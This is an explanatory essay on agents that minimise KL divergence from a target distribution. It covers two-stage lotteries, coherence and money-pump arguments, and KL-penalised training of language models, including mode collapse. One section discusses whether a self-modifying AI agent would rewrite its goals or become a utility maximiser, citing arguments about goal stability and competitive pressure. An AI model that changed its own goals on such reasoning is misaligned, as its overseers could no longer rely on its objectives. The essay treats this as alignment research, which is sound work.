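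In the coin example, V is 0.511 after heads and 0 after tails. If the program can't influence the coin, V before the toss is the ordinary average, 0.255. If it can bias the coin, the best probability of each result is proportional to p(c) × exp(−V(c)), which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The program therefore makes heads come up with probability 0.375, and V before the toss falls to −ln(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.223. The sum inside the logarithm, 0.8, is the total target probability of the histories that can occur.

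KL control, which began with Todorov's work, uses this recursion. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) rewrites each step as a small matching problem, where the target is the passive probability of each next state, reweighted to favour states with lower future costs. *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017), a paper on a statistical sampling method, derives a Bellman recursion from a KL problem over whole paths and notes that the KL costs make the minimisation at each step tractable.

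Kappen and colleagues compute the best policy by passing sums backwards from the last step, as in the coin example. In one of their tests, an agent has eight steps to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Conditioning on the past makes the agent consistent, but the optimal policy is still not deterministic, since it moves the first block left or right with equal probability.

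Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions at each step, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, use the penalty in a model of how to tell agents apart by offering them incentives. Their formula splits the divergence between the agent's trajectories and the reference trajectories into a sum of divergences between policies, one per step. The environment's probabilities drop out because both distributions share them. Their sum discounts later steps, whereas the exact chain rule gives every step full weight, so the two agree only without discounting. Discounted objectives still have a Bellman equation, but they no longer measure the divergence between distributions over whole histories.

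### Lotteries with two stages

Economists reached a similar position by asking whether an agent has to satisfy Reduction, the axiom that only a lottery's final odds matter. In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, Segal (1990) studied lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Under a second axiom, compound independence, replacing one ticket with a better one always improves the whole lottery. Segal showed that the two axioms, together with continuity, imply expected utility, but either one alone is compatible with any ranking of one-stage lotteries.

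A KL agent can therefore keep either Reduction or compound independence. The plan-keeping agent with a target for songs keeps Reduction but gives up compound independence. It prefers a (0.6, 0.4) ticket to a (0.2, 0.8) ticket on their own, but prefers the (0.2, 0.8) ticket when the ticket comes on tails and heads gives A. The agent with the history target keeps compound independence, since it averages the scores of the tickets, but gives up Reduction for songs. A on heads with a (0.6, 0.4) ticket on tails gives the same overall odds of each song as a (0.8, 0.2) ticket on both sides, but the first scores −0.255 and the second −0.092.

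Giving up Reduction can make the timing of a draw matter. Suppose the target gives A and B equal probability whatever a fair coin shows. The divergence is 0.693 if the coin decides the song (the early draw) and zero if a separate draw decides it after the toss (the late draw). The program would accept a penalty of up to 0.693 nats to have the song settled later. The preference reverses if the target gives A probability 0.9 after heads and B probability 0.9 after tails, since the divergence is then 0.105 for the early draw and 0.511 for the late one.

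*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) introduced preferences of this kind, in which two lotteries with the same odds can differ in value because one resolves earlier. The paper's agents still satisfy independence for uncertainty that resolves at a single date, but a KL agent does not.

People may not share the taste. Dillenberger describes an experiment by Halevy in which the behavior of about 40% of subjects fit a model that keeps compound independence but drops Reduction and expected utility. These subjects priced a lottery that resolved entirely at the first stage about the same as one that resolved entirely at the second, and they priced both higher than one that resolved gradually.

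Some sensitivity to timing may be hard to avoid in models that depart from standard expected utility. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) finds that standard models of choice over time can't generally combine consistent planning, indifference to when risk resolves, and separate attitudes to time and risk. The history agent plans consistently because its target includes the order of events, so a designer who wants only a particular mix of songs has to check what that target implies about timing.

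## Do coherence arguments push the agent towards a single utility function?

Coherence arguments give a KL agent a reason to keep to its plans, but not to replace its target with a utility function. The claim that such an agent "is really" a utility maximiser, or will turn into one, can mean three things. An observer might be able to describe its behaviour as maximising some utility function. The agent might choose to become a maximiser. Or outside pressure might make it one.

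An observer can find a utility function that fits any single choice the agent makes, but the function changes with the available options. If the agent permanently adopted one of these functions, it would usually do worse by its own standard. Others can no longer exploit the agent once it keeps to its plan, but competition for resources can still put it at a disadvantage.

### A utility function for each menu

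Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, studied rankings of lotteries that are smooth but not linear in the probabilities. An agent with such a ranking judges small changes to a lottery almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. The utility function in this approximation, called the local utility function, measures how fast the agent's score for the lottery rises as each outcome becomes more likely.

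For a KL agent the score is −Σ q(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ), and its slope with respect to q(x) is −ln( q(x)/p(x) ) − 1. The −1 is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect any ranking. If q\* is the distribution the agent chooses, its local utility function is therefore:

u\*(x) = −ln( q\*(x) / p(x) )

This is positive for outcomes that q\* produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The score of any other lottery q then splits exactly into two parts:

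score of q = Σ q(x) u\*(x) − KL(q‖q\*)

The first part is an expected utility, and the second is the error in treating the agent as a maximiser. The error is very small close to q\*. For example, moving one percentage point of probability away from (0.6, 0.4) gives an error of 0.0002. If the agent can mix its options freely, q\* also has the highest expected local utility on the menu, which restates the earlier condition for mixing.

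Suppose the music program's target is a 0.7 chance of a familiar song (A) and a 0.3 chance of a new one (B), and its menu lets it choose any chance of A within a certain range.

| Available chance of A | Chosen chance of A | Local utility of A | Local utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.154 | −0.288 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | −0.134 | 0.405 |
| 0.2 to 0.95 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The program acts as if A were better on the first menu and as if B were better on the second, so no single utility function on songs fits both choices. Someone who inferred a utility function from the first menu would expect the program to choose 0.95 on the second, which is 0.201 nats from the target, but it chooses 0.8, which is 0.026 nats away. Bardsley (1993) makes the general point in *Local utility functions* that a local utility function changes when the risk changes a lot.

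On the third menu the program can match its target, and its local utility is the same for both songs. A maximiser of that utility would be indifferent between all chances from 0.2 to 0.95, so only the error term explains why the program chooses 0.7.

*Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) relates the set of an agent's local utility functions to the rankings that stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with any third one. It interprets these rankings as the comparisons a decision-maker feels sure about. A KL agent has no such comparisons between different lotteries. Its local utility can take any shape, depending on the current distribution, so each of its preferences can be reversed by some mixture. For example, the agent prefers a perfect match to its target, (0.7, 0.3), over A for certain. But if each is mixed half and half with B, the match becomes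 (0.35, 0.65), which is 0.260 nats from the target, while A for certain becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.087 nats away.

### What a reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding question is whether a designer can express a goal as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, and ask when a reward that depends only on the latest event reproduces that ranking.

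The ranking must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition about time. Under this condition, putting the same event in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor that is at most 1 and depends only on that event. With ordinary undiscounted reward, the factor is 1 because the event adds the same amount to the value of both histories.

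If the first four axioms hold and the fifth fails, a designer can still reward the agent for the change in utility from each new event, but calculating this reward may require a complete record of past events. Three of the goals discussed so far differ in which of these axioms they satisfy.

| Goal | Four axioms | Fifth condition | Reward that expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of ln p over the songs | Hold | Holds | A fixed reward for each kind of song |
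| Right shares of songs within each run | Hold | Fails | One that depends on the songs already played |
| Right chances of each song | Independence fails | Not needed to settle the matter | None |

The second row fails, for example, when the target is an even split between A and B. A run of A alone and a run of B alone are then equally good, but putting A in front of each gives AA, which scores −0.693, and AB, which scores 0. Multiplying by a factor can't turn a difference of zero into one of 0.693. A designer can handle this by rewarding B after A and A after B. In the third row, no amount of memory helps, because every reward on histories gives an expected utility and the goal isn't an expected utility.

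*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* finds a similar limit for goals about the distribution of total reward. Even when the agent can see a running total of its past rewards, a designer can reduce such a goal to an ordinary reward only if the goal is an expected utility and meets a condition on discounting.

One of the paper's examples of a goal that fails is matching a reference distribution. The paper measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the target gives totals of 0 and 1 equal probability, then a certain 0 and a certain 1 are equally far from the target, but a fair coin toss between them matches it.

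The paper's planning method doesn't work for that goal either, although it can handle some goals that aren't expected utilities. One of these treats every chance of a negative total, however small, as equally unacceptable. With this goal, mixing can turn a preference into a tie but never reverses it, whereas mixing does reverse a KL agent's preferences.

A designer can get around these limits by changing the reward during training. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) first prove that some convex goals have no fixed reward whose optimal policies are exactly those that best serve the goal. They show this by noting that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but for some goals, such as visiting states as evenly as possible, no deterministic policy is optimal.

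They then describe training as a game between two algorithms, one that sets the reward and one that learns a policy that does well under it. In the simplest version, the reward is the downhill slope of the goal at the average of all the policies so far. For a KL goal, this reward is the local utility function. Here is how the game works for the music program when the first policy is a fair coin toss and each later policy is the best response to the latest reward.

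| Round | Policy | Average share of A so far | Next reward for A | Next reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 2 | Always A | 0.75 | −0.069 | 0.182 |
| 3 | Always B | 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 4 | Always A | 0.625 | 0.113 | −0.223 |
| 5 | Always A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

After five rounds the average matches the target and the reward is flat. A designer who kept only the latest policy would have a program that always plays familiar songs. Zahavy and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average, which the program can produce by picking one of the five policies at random for each run.

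Their analysis also assumes that the slope stays bounded, but the slope of the KL divergence is infinite for an outcome that no policy has produced yet. Starting with a coin toss avoids the infinite slope here. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the same kind of changing reward to train sets of diverse policies.

An agent with a distributional goal can consist entirely of reward-maximising parts. From the second round on, the learner maximises its current reward, and the target affects the learner only through the rule that changes the reward.

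### Putting the chance into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can also redefine the outcomes. Suppose an outcome records both the song and the chance it had of playing, as in "A, after a 0.7 chance". If each such outcome has utility ln( p(x)/q(x) ), then the expected utility of any lottery over songs is −KL(q‖p). A KL agent that keeps to its plans then maximises a single, fixed utility function.

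The drawback of including an outcome's probability in its description is that independence no longer rules out any preferences. "A, for certain" can only happen if A has probability 1, so a fair toss between "A, for certain" and "B, for certain" would instead produce "A, after a 0.5 chance" or "B, after a 0.5 chance". No two options can be mixed with the same third lottery, so the agent never faces a choice that would test the axiom.

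As a result, the utility function is no longer unique. Another function gives both songs the value −KL(q‖p), so that a song is worth as much as the draw that produced it. It ranks every possible lottery the same way as the first function, but the two disagree about individual outcomes. If a new song plays after a 1% chance, the first function values it at 3.4 and the second at −0.309. The first describes an agent that places a high value on unlikely songs, while the second describes one that cares about a well-matched draw. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem normally fixes everything about a utility function except its zero and unit, but it relies on lotteries that are impossible here.

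Rohin Shah raises a general version of this worry in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He uses the construction mentioned at the start, in which any policy maximises a utility function that awards a point whenever the agent follows that policy. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, yet neither seems to want anything. Shah concludes that if outcomes are complete histories, requiring an agent to maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour.

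A KL agent that tosses a coin is slightly harder to fit with a utility function on histories. The function can give the point for either song, but then a 50/50 mix scores as well as a 70/30 one. If the program uses a pseudo-random generator and the history includes the seed, the function can give the point for whichever song the generator picks. It then fits every choice the program makes again, even though the program's target does not appear in it.

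Gustafsson's principle, that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, limits such redescriptions. The mother with one treat can count "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome because she cares about fairness, but the principle doesn't allow adding the chance just to rescue the axiom. The music program is a borderline case. It cares about the chances of the songs, but as a feature of the whole lottery, and its target doesn't make any particular familiar song better for having been likely.

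Including the chance in the outcome also doesn't protect an agent that rescores its options. In the earlier ticket pump, the program gives up a new song for a familiar one after the coin lands on heads. Under the first utility function above, this swap replaces an outcome worth 0 ("B, after a 0.3 chance") with one worth −0.357 ("A, for certain"). A maximiser of that function wouldn't make the swap, so the function doesn't describe the program, which can be exploited just as before.

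### Fixing the outcomes in advance

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) reply to the charge that coherence arguments are empty. They argue that coherence concerns maximising utility over some specific part of the world, such as its final state, rather than over anything at all. Their theorem applies to an agent that moves through a series of states with no chance events, where only the last state has value.

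Some policies are then optimal only if every final state is equally good. The simplest case is an agent that can reach any state at any step but always stays where it is. For any two states, staying put is optimal in both only if each is at least as good as the other, so all the states must have the same value.

The full proof works backwards from the end. If, at the same step, a policy sometimes picks one state over another and sometimes the reverse, the best results reachable from the two must be equally good. If chains of these equalities connect every final state, the policy can be justified only by giving all final states the same value. Otherwise, some set of unequal values can justify it too.

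This answers Shah, because a policy can fail the test. It also shows that coherence arguments don't need exploiters, since the theorem doesn't involve trades. But it gives an odd result for a KL agent. Suppose the program takes twenty steps to reach a final state, and tosses a biased coin at the start that sends it to A 70% of the time and to B 30%. The theorem's reasoning extends to this case. A maximiser mixes two routes only if they are equally good, so A and B must have the same value. By that test, the program looks indifferent between A and B, although it may work hard to get the 70% right.

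Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if an incoherent system resembles a utility maximiser, it must mainly pursue short-range goals. That may be true of many systems, but a KL agent with a target distribution over final states is an exception in spirit, since it steers over long ranges towards something that isn't a utility. Wentworth and Lorell say the most important way their theorem is a toy is that it leaves out uncertainty, and that uncertainty about the current state would break the proof. Chance is also what makes a KL agent differ from a maximiser.

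### Would the agent choose to become a maximiser?

An agent that can rewrite itself will judge each possible successor by its present goal. In the discussion of the December 2024 LessWrong post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes uses this to argue that many kinds of goal are stable. He reasons that a capable agent changes itself because it planned to, and that an agent that cares about something will give a low rating to a plan to stop caring about it.

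We can calculate the scores for a KL agent in the fair-coin problem with the target (0.6, 0.4), where heads brings a familiar song and the agent chooses after tails. The agent rescores its options after chance events and correctly predicts that it will. Before the toss, it can either stay as it is or change itself into something else.

| What the program becomes | Chance of B after tails | Ex ante divergence |
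|---|---|---|
| No change: it rescores after the toss | 0.4 | 0.092 |
| An agent that keeps to the best plan | 0.8 | 0 |
| A maximiser of ln p, which favours A | 0 | 0.511 |
| A maximiser of a utility that favours B | 1 | 0.020 |

The program would bind itself to its plan. It would reject the evidence objective, the utility function people most often associate with a target, because adopting it would be far worse than making no change.

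The last row shows that a program that couldn't bind itself to a plan would do better if it became a maximiser that always wants new songs. So a rescoring agent can have a reason to adopt a utility function. But the function has to be designed for this one problem, and it favours the song that the target makes less likely. If the program later had a free choice of songs, it would play only new ones, at a divergence of 0.916 from the target.

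No successor can do better than one that follows the best plan, because that plan already has the lowest divergence available. A maximiser can do equally well if a single ranking of the songs picks the right option from every menu, but often no ranking does. Suppose the program has the target (0.7, 0.3) and will face one of the two narrow menus above, each with probability one half. It can plan to choose a 0.6 chance of A from the first menu and a 0.8 chance from the second, which gives A its target probability of 0.7 overall. A maximiser that favours A would choose 0.6 and 0.95, missing the target by 0.014 nats, and one that favours B would choose 0.2 and 0.8, missing it by 0.087 nats.

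Goals aren't always stable, however. Byrnes cites a list from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of situations in which an agent serves its goals best by changing them. One is when the goals take too much storage or processing. That could well apply to a KL agent. Unlike an agent with a fixed preference for A, it has to keep a record of other branches, and it has to plan for the right shares within a run, which can be extremely hard.

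Whether the saved effort is worth it depends on the target. With (0.99, 0.01) and a free choice of songs, always playing A scores 0.01 nats worse than the right mixture, so the program would switch to it if the effort of calculating and carrying out the mixture outweighed that loss. With (0.7, 0.3), the effort would have to outweigh a loss of 0.357 nats. Switching for this reason wouldn't show that the agent's old goal was incoherent, because the agent would just be approximating that goal with less effort.

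### Pressure from exploiters

The usual argument about advanced AI starts from a supposed theorem that agents which don't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denies that this theorem exists and says that the theorems people cite prove something else.

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey show when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. They don't mention exploitation.
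- Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can be made to lose money for certain, limit an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on disputable premises. Thornley mainly disputes the argument for completeness. He considers agents that, for some pairs of options, neither prefer one to the other nor find them equally good. Such an agent can avoid being money-pumped by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This policy never forces it to act against a preference, because it can choose either option when it has no preference between them.

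This does little for a KL agent, because its preferences are complete and have no gaps where the policy could help. The policy also doesn't protect it from the ticket pump. If a rescoring program declines the 0.1 fee and the coin lands on heads, it scores its two remaining songs at −0.357 and −1.204. Both are worse than the −0.1 it turned down, so the policy forbids every option it has left. Thornley's reasoning assumes that at least one later option is no worse than the earlier ones, but a chance event can make that assumption false for an agent that rescores.

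One commenter objected to Thornley's title, saying that by the same reasoning one could write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that disputes the assumptions of Arrow's theorem about elections. The objection has some merit, since every theorem has assumptions. For a KL agent, the relevant theorem is Hammond's, which implies that the agent must give up separability, dynamic consistency or its goal, but doesn't determine which.

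Whether a strategy is dominated also depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose the program ranks song A above song B, but tosses a biased coin and plays A on tails and B on heads. Always playing A would give the same song on tails and a higher-ranked one on heads. The program's policy is therefore dominated if it cares about the song each toss brings, even though nobody has charged it anything, but if it cares only about the distribution of songs, its policy is better than always playing A. An argument that starts from domination can't settle which of these the program cares about.

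Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed AI, though they may not prove that advanced AI will be goal-directed. AI Impacts likewise describes a non-zero pressure on a system that is already somewhat goal-directed. Such pressure is plausible for a KL agent that rescores, since it wastes resources and would benefit from stopping. But the pressure is towards keeping to its plan, which removes the whole loss without changing the target.

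Grace describes a goal-directed agent as one that consistently makes favoured outcomes more likely. A KL agent doesn't fit that description even when nobody can exploit it, because it aims to raise the probability of familiar songs only up to their target levels.

### Pressure from competitors

Competition can push agents towards a single utility function even though exploitation can't. Byrnes points out that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents with other concerns, in the sense of having more effect on the distant future. He considers this true almost by definition.

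The same reasoning applies to a KL agent. A program designed to play only familiar songs will play more of them than one designed to play familiar songs 70% of the time. Playing fewer isn't a failure by the second program's standards, and it matters only if something rewards programs for the number of familiar songs they play.

The pressure towards a single utility function is serious when the target covers a resource that agents need. Suppose an agent can double its wealth or leave it unchanged in each round, and its target gives doubling a probability of 0.7. If it doubles seven times in ten rounds, it ends with 128 times its original wealth, while a rival that always doubles ends with 1,024 times its original wealth. If wealth decides which agents survive or get copied, agents like the rival will take over, even though nobody has money-pumped the first agent. A target for songs alone doesn't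 have this weakness, because the agent can gather resources as eagerly as any maximiser and then use them to produce the target mixture of songs.

The LessWrong post questions how far such arguments go. Agents that care only about the distant future may find it useful to create others that care about different things. For example, a mind that wants to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. The first mind would then have a large effect on the future, but the future wouldn't necessarily be filled with agents like it.

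### Are maximisers the only stable kind of agent?

More broadly, the post suggests that expected-utility maximisers may be one of several kinds of mind that tend to preserve and strengthen themselves. Its main example is an economy, which the author credits to Garrabrant. An economy has no fixed utility function, yet it becomes better at achieving things over time.

It also violates independence. Suppose Ann wants parks, Ben wants roads, and they have equal amounts of money. If there is no risk of a flood, they build equal amounts of each. Then suppose a flood becomes possible, and Ben, who fears it more, pays Ann for a promise of help if it comes. If no flood comes, Ben has less money than Ann, so they build more parks than roads. The possibility of a flood has changed the economy's preference between parks and roads even in the case where there is no flood.

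The author offers this only as a possible example, because they don't know of a mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself against thieves or invaders, or of how a utility maximiser could remain a unified mind without new goals taking over parts of it. The post is a conjecture, and the comments below it are informal arguments. One commenter blames the focus on maximisers on engineers' historical habit of reducing every aim to a single number. A KL agent also reduces everything to one number, but that number isn't the average of any utility function on its outcomes, so the habit isn't quite the same thing as expected utility.

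A KL agent that keeps to its plans is a clearer candidate than an economy for a second stable kind of agent. It has a precise goal, it resists exploitation, and by its own score it has no reason to change its goal except to save computation. It is still less robust than a maximiser in one respect, because it needs a record of other branches and a maximiser does not. If it loses that record, it starts to rescore and becomes exploitable again. A target over whole histories would remove this weakness, provided the target covered every chance event.

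## What do AI systems trained on such objectives do?

Developers fine-tune many language models on an objective that amounts to a distributional goal for the model's text. The resulting models often produce text that doesn't match the target distribution, and there is little evidence that any of them has a distributional goal of its own.

### The target behind a KL penalty

A language model gives a probability to every possible text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its texts earn more reward. They usually also penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. If q(x) is the current probability of text x, p₀(x) its probability under the reference and r(x) its reward, training maximises:

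J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p₀)

The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. Now define a new distribution, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

p(x) = p₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives:

ln( q(x)/p(x) ) = ln( q(x)/p₀(x) ) − r(x)/β + ln Z

Averaging both sides under q, multiplying by −β and rearranging then gives:

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖p)

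The first term doesn't depend on q, so maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the divergence from p, even if the model can produce only some distributions.

Suppose a chatbot recommends familiar and new songs equally often before training, and training gives a reward of 1 for familiar songs and 0 for new ones. With β = 1.18, the target is to recommend familiar songs with probability 0.7 and new ones with probability 0.3. Always recommending familiar songs gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.818, or 0.182 in total. Matching the target gives a total of 0.603. The difference, 0.421, is β times the divergence of always recommending familiar songs from the target, which is 0.357.

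Kappen and colleagues had rearranged control costs in the same way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the idea to language models. They treat the reference as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the target as the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. They argue that the penalty does more than keep training stable. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-reward texts, and they think nobody would want that even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences.

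One can still describe the objective as expected reward, but the reward for a text then has to be r(x) + β ln( p₀(x)/q(x) ), which depends on q(x), the model's probability of producing that text. This makes the probability part of the outcome, as the redescription of the music program did. Korbak and colleagues consider this description uninformative. They point out that maximising reward without the divergence leads to degenerate models, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well and are not reinforcement learning.

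### A target for outputs

The training algorithm minimises the divergence in this identity. The model it produces could have a different goal or none. Matching a target distribution does not require preferences, as a loaded die can match a target of (0.7, 0.3).

The target also applies only to the model's text, not to what happens afterwards. Suppose a streaming service replaces half of the chatbot's recommendations with familiar songs. An agent that knew this and aimed for 30% of the songs listeners hear to be new would recommend new songs 60% of the time. Training a model only to recommend new songs 30% of the time doesn't reward it for compensating, so listeners would hear them 15% of the time.

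A language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the target covers the whole sequence. By the chain rule, a perfectly trained model's later choices within a single text would not conflict with its plan. If the model also uses tools or talks to people, their responses are chance events outside this target unless the designer includes them.

### Right and wrong answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Expected reward alone cannot distinguish a model that produces many different correct solutions from one that always repeats the same correct solution, since both score 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how a KL penalty breaks the tie.

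Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.3, solves it by a rare method with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets it wrong. The identity gives these targets:

| β | Common correct method | Rare correct method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Close to 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Close to 0 |

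The correct methods stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout. As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

A designer can't make the filtered model the target and minimise the reverse KL. Standard language models give every text some probability, including wrong answers, so they all have an infinite reverse KL from the filtered model. The forward KL is finite. At β = 0.2 in the example, the forward KL from the filtered model to the penalised target is only 0.01 nats.

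The same β also implies different targets for different reference models. To aim for 90% correct answers, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing the desired share of correct answers and calculating β from it.

### When a model cannot reach its target

Dymetman then tested a case in which the trained model couldn't represent the filtered model. Each sequence had three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepted it if the first and last tokens matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were correct, and the reference model produced one of these nine about 35% of the time. The trained model generated the last token from the middle token alone, so it couldn't reproduce all the links between first and last tokens. Training started from the reference model and followed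 the exact gradient of the objective.

| β | Entropy after training | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives nearly half its probability to correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. So a smaller β moved the target closer to the filtered model but the trained model further from it.

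Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the restriction on the model, but the restriction doesn't explain why the model collapsed to a single sequence. A restricted model could always start and end with 0 and vary the middle token in the reference model's proportions. It would always be correct, and it would be closer to the reference than a model that always writes 000, so it would score higher at every β. Training didn't find this better policy. Dymetman also found that a model without the restriction collapsed at small β, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem. This also suggests that training failed to reach the best available policy.

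The restricted model can also get much closer to the filtered model. The version with the lowest forward KL has a divergence of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model. But only 39% of that version's sequences are correct, so a developer who needs correct answers might still choose the collapsed model.

### Is the collapse in the target or in the training?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of variety often follows from the objective itself. Dividing the target probability of one text by that of another removes Z:

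p(x)/p(y) = ( p₀(x)/p₀(y) ) × exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β )

With β = 0.001, if one text's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities becomes about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. A model that matches such a target perfectly produces almost no variety in its output.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference does. This is consistent with the earlier result, and both are correct, because a probability can be positive but too small for anyone to see the action. The proof rules out a strictly deterministic model, but it doesn't guarantee useful variety.

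If two texts have the same reward, the penalised target keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model, whatever β is, so a rare correct method stays rare compared with a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good texts that are improbable under the reference model. In the example with two correct methods, adding β ln 3 to the rare one's reward makes the two equally probable. The researchers report that this kind of adjustment increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

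That explanation can't account for every loss of variety. Researchers often measure variety by the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. With a right-or-wrong reward, the penalised target gives correct answers more total probability than the reference model does, so a model that matched the target would also be more likely than the reference model to solve the problem within 16 attempts. A trained model that is less likely to do so has therefore missed its target.

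In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found such a fall when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to write database queries. The figures are percentages of problems solved. Bird is the test set closest to the training data, Spider contains different database questions, and the last column averages six sets of mathematics problems with 8 to 64 attempts each.

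| Training | Bird, single attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| Reward only | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reward and reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Reward and forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

All three kinds of training improved the model's success rate with a single attempt, but on Bird they lowered its success rate with 16 attempts below the level before training. On Bird, reverse KL preserved more of the model's original ability than reward alone did, and about as much as forward KL. On mathematics, reverse KL did worst of the three, while forward KL preserved the model's original ability. So Li and colleagues' claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of this ability fits their results on mathematics but not those on Bird.

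The forward-KL method also changes more than the order of the arguments. When at least six of eight answers drawn from the untrained model were right, the method trained the model to keep giving probability to a correct answer from the untrained model. On the other training problems, it used only the reward. A standard penalty applies to every problem, so some of the difference may come from which problems the penalty applied to.

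Applying a related divergence to all the problems raised success on Bird over 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the untrained model's rate, but lowered success on a single attempt to 57.4%. The loss also isn't universal. With a Qwen model already strong at mathematics, average success over several attempts rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL and to 70.4% with forward KL.

Because these tests don't compare the frequencies of different answers with the target, a rise in success can't show that a model matched the target, although a fall can show that it missed.

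### Training for variety

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates a pressure towards collapse, which the KL penalty merely opposes. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The adjusted rewards are then equal only when the probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. The adjusted reward changes during training, like the one in the music program's training game.

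*FlowRL* (2025) instead trains a language model to match the full distribution of rewards over ways of reasoning. On mathematics problems, it improved average results by 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two widely used methods that maximise reward. These accuracy gains support distribution matching as a way to train a model to solve problems. A KL penalty already implies a similar target, so some of the gain may come from how FlowRL approaches its target.

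Matching a target in this way requires estimating the scaling number Z for each prompt, and *FlowRL* trains a separate network to do this. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that this network becomes unstable when trained together with a very large model, and estimates Z from a group of sampled answers instead.

The question of variety also arises for robots, which may have several acceptable places to go. Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for visiting many goals often and evenly. Their score isn't a KL divergence. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in goal state s, with earlier steps counting more, the score is:

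Σ ( d(s) − d(s)²/2 ), summed over the goals

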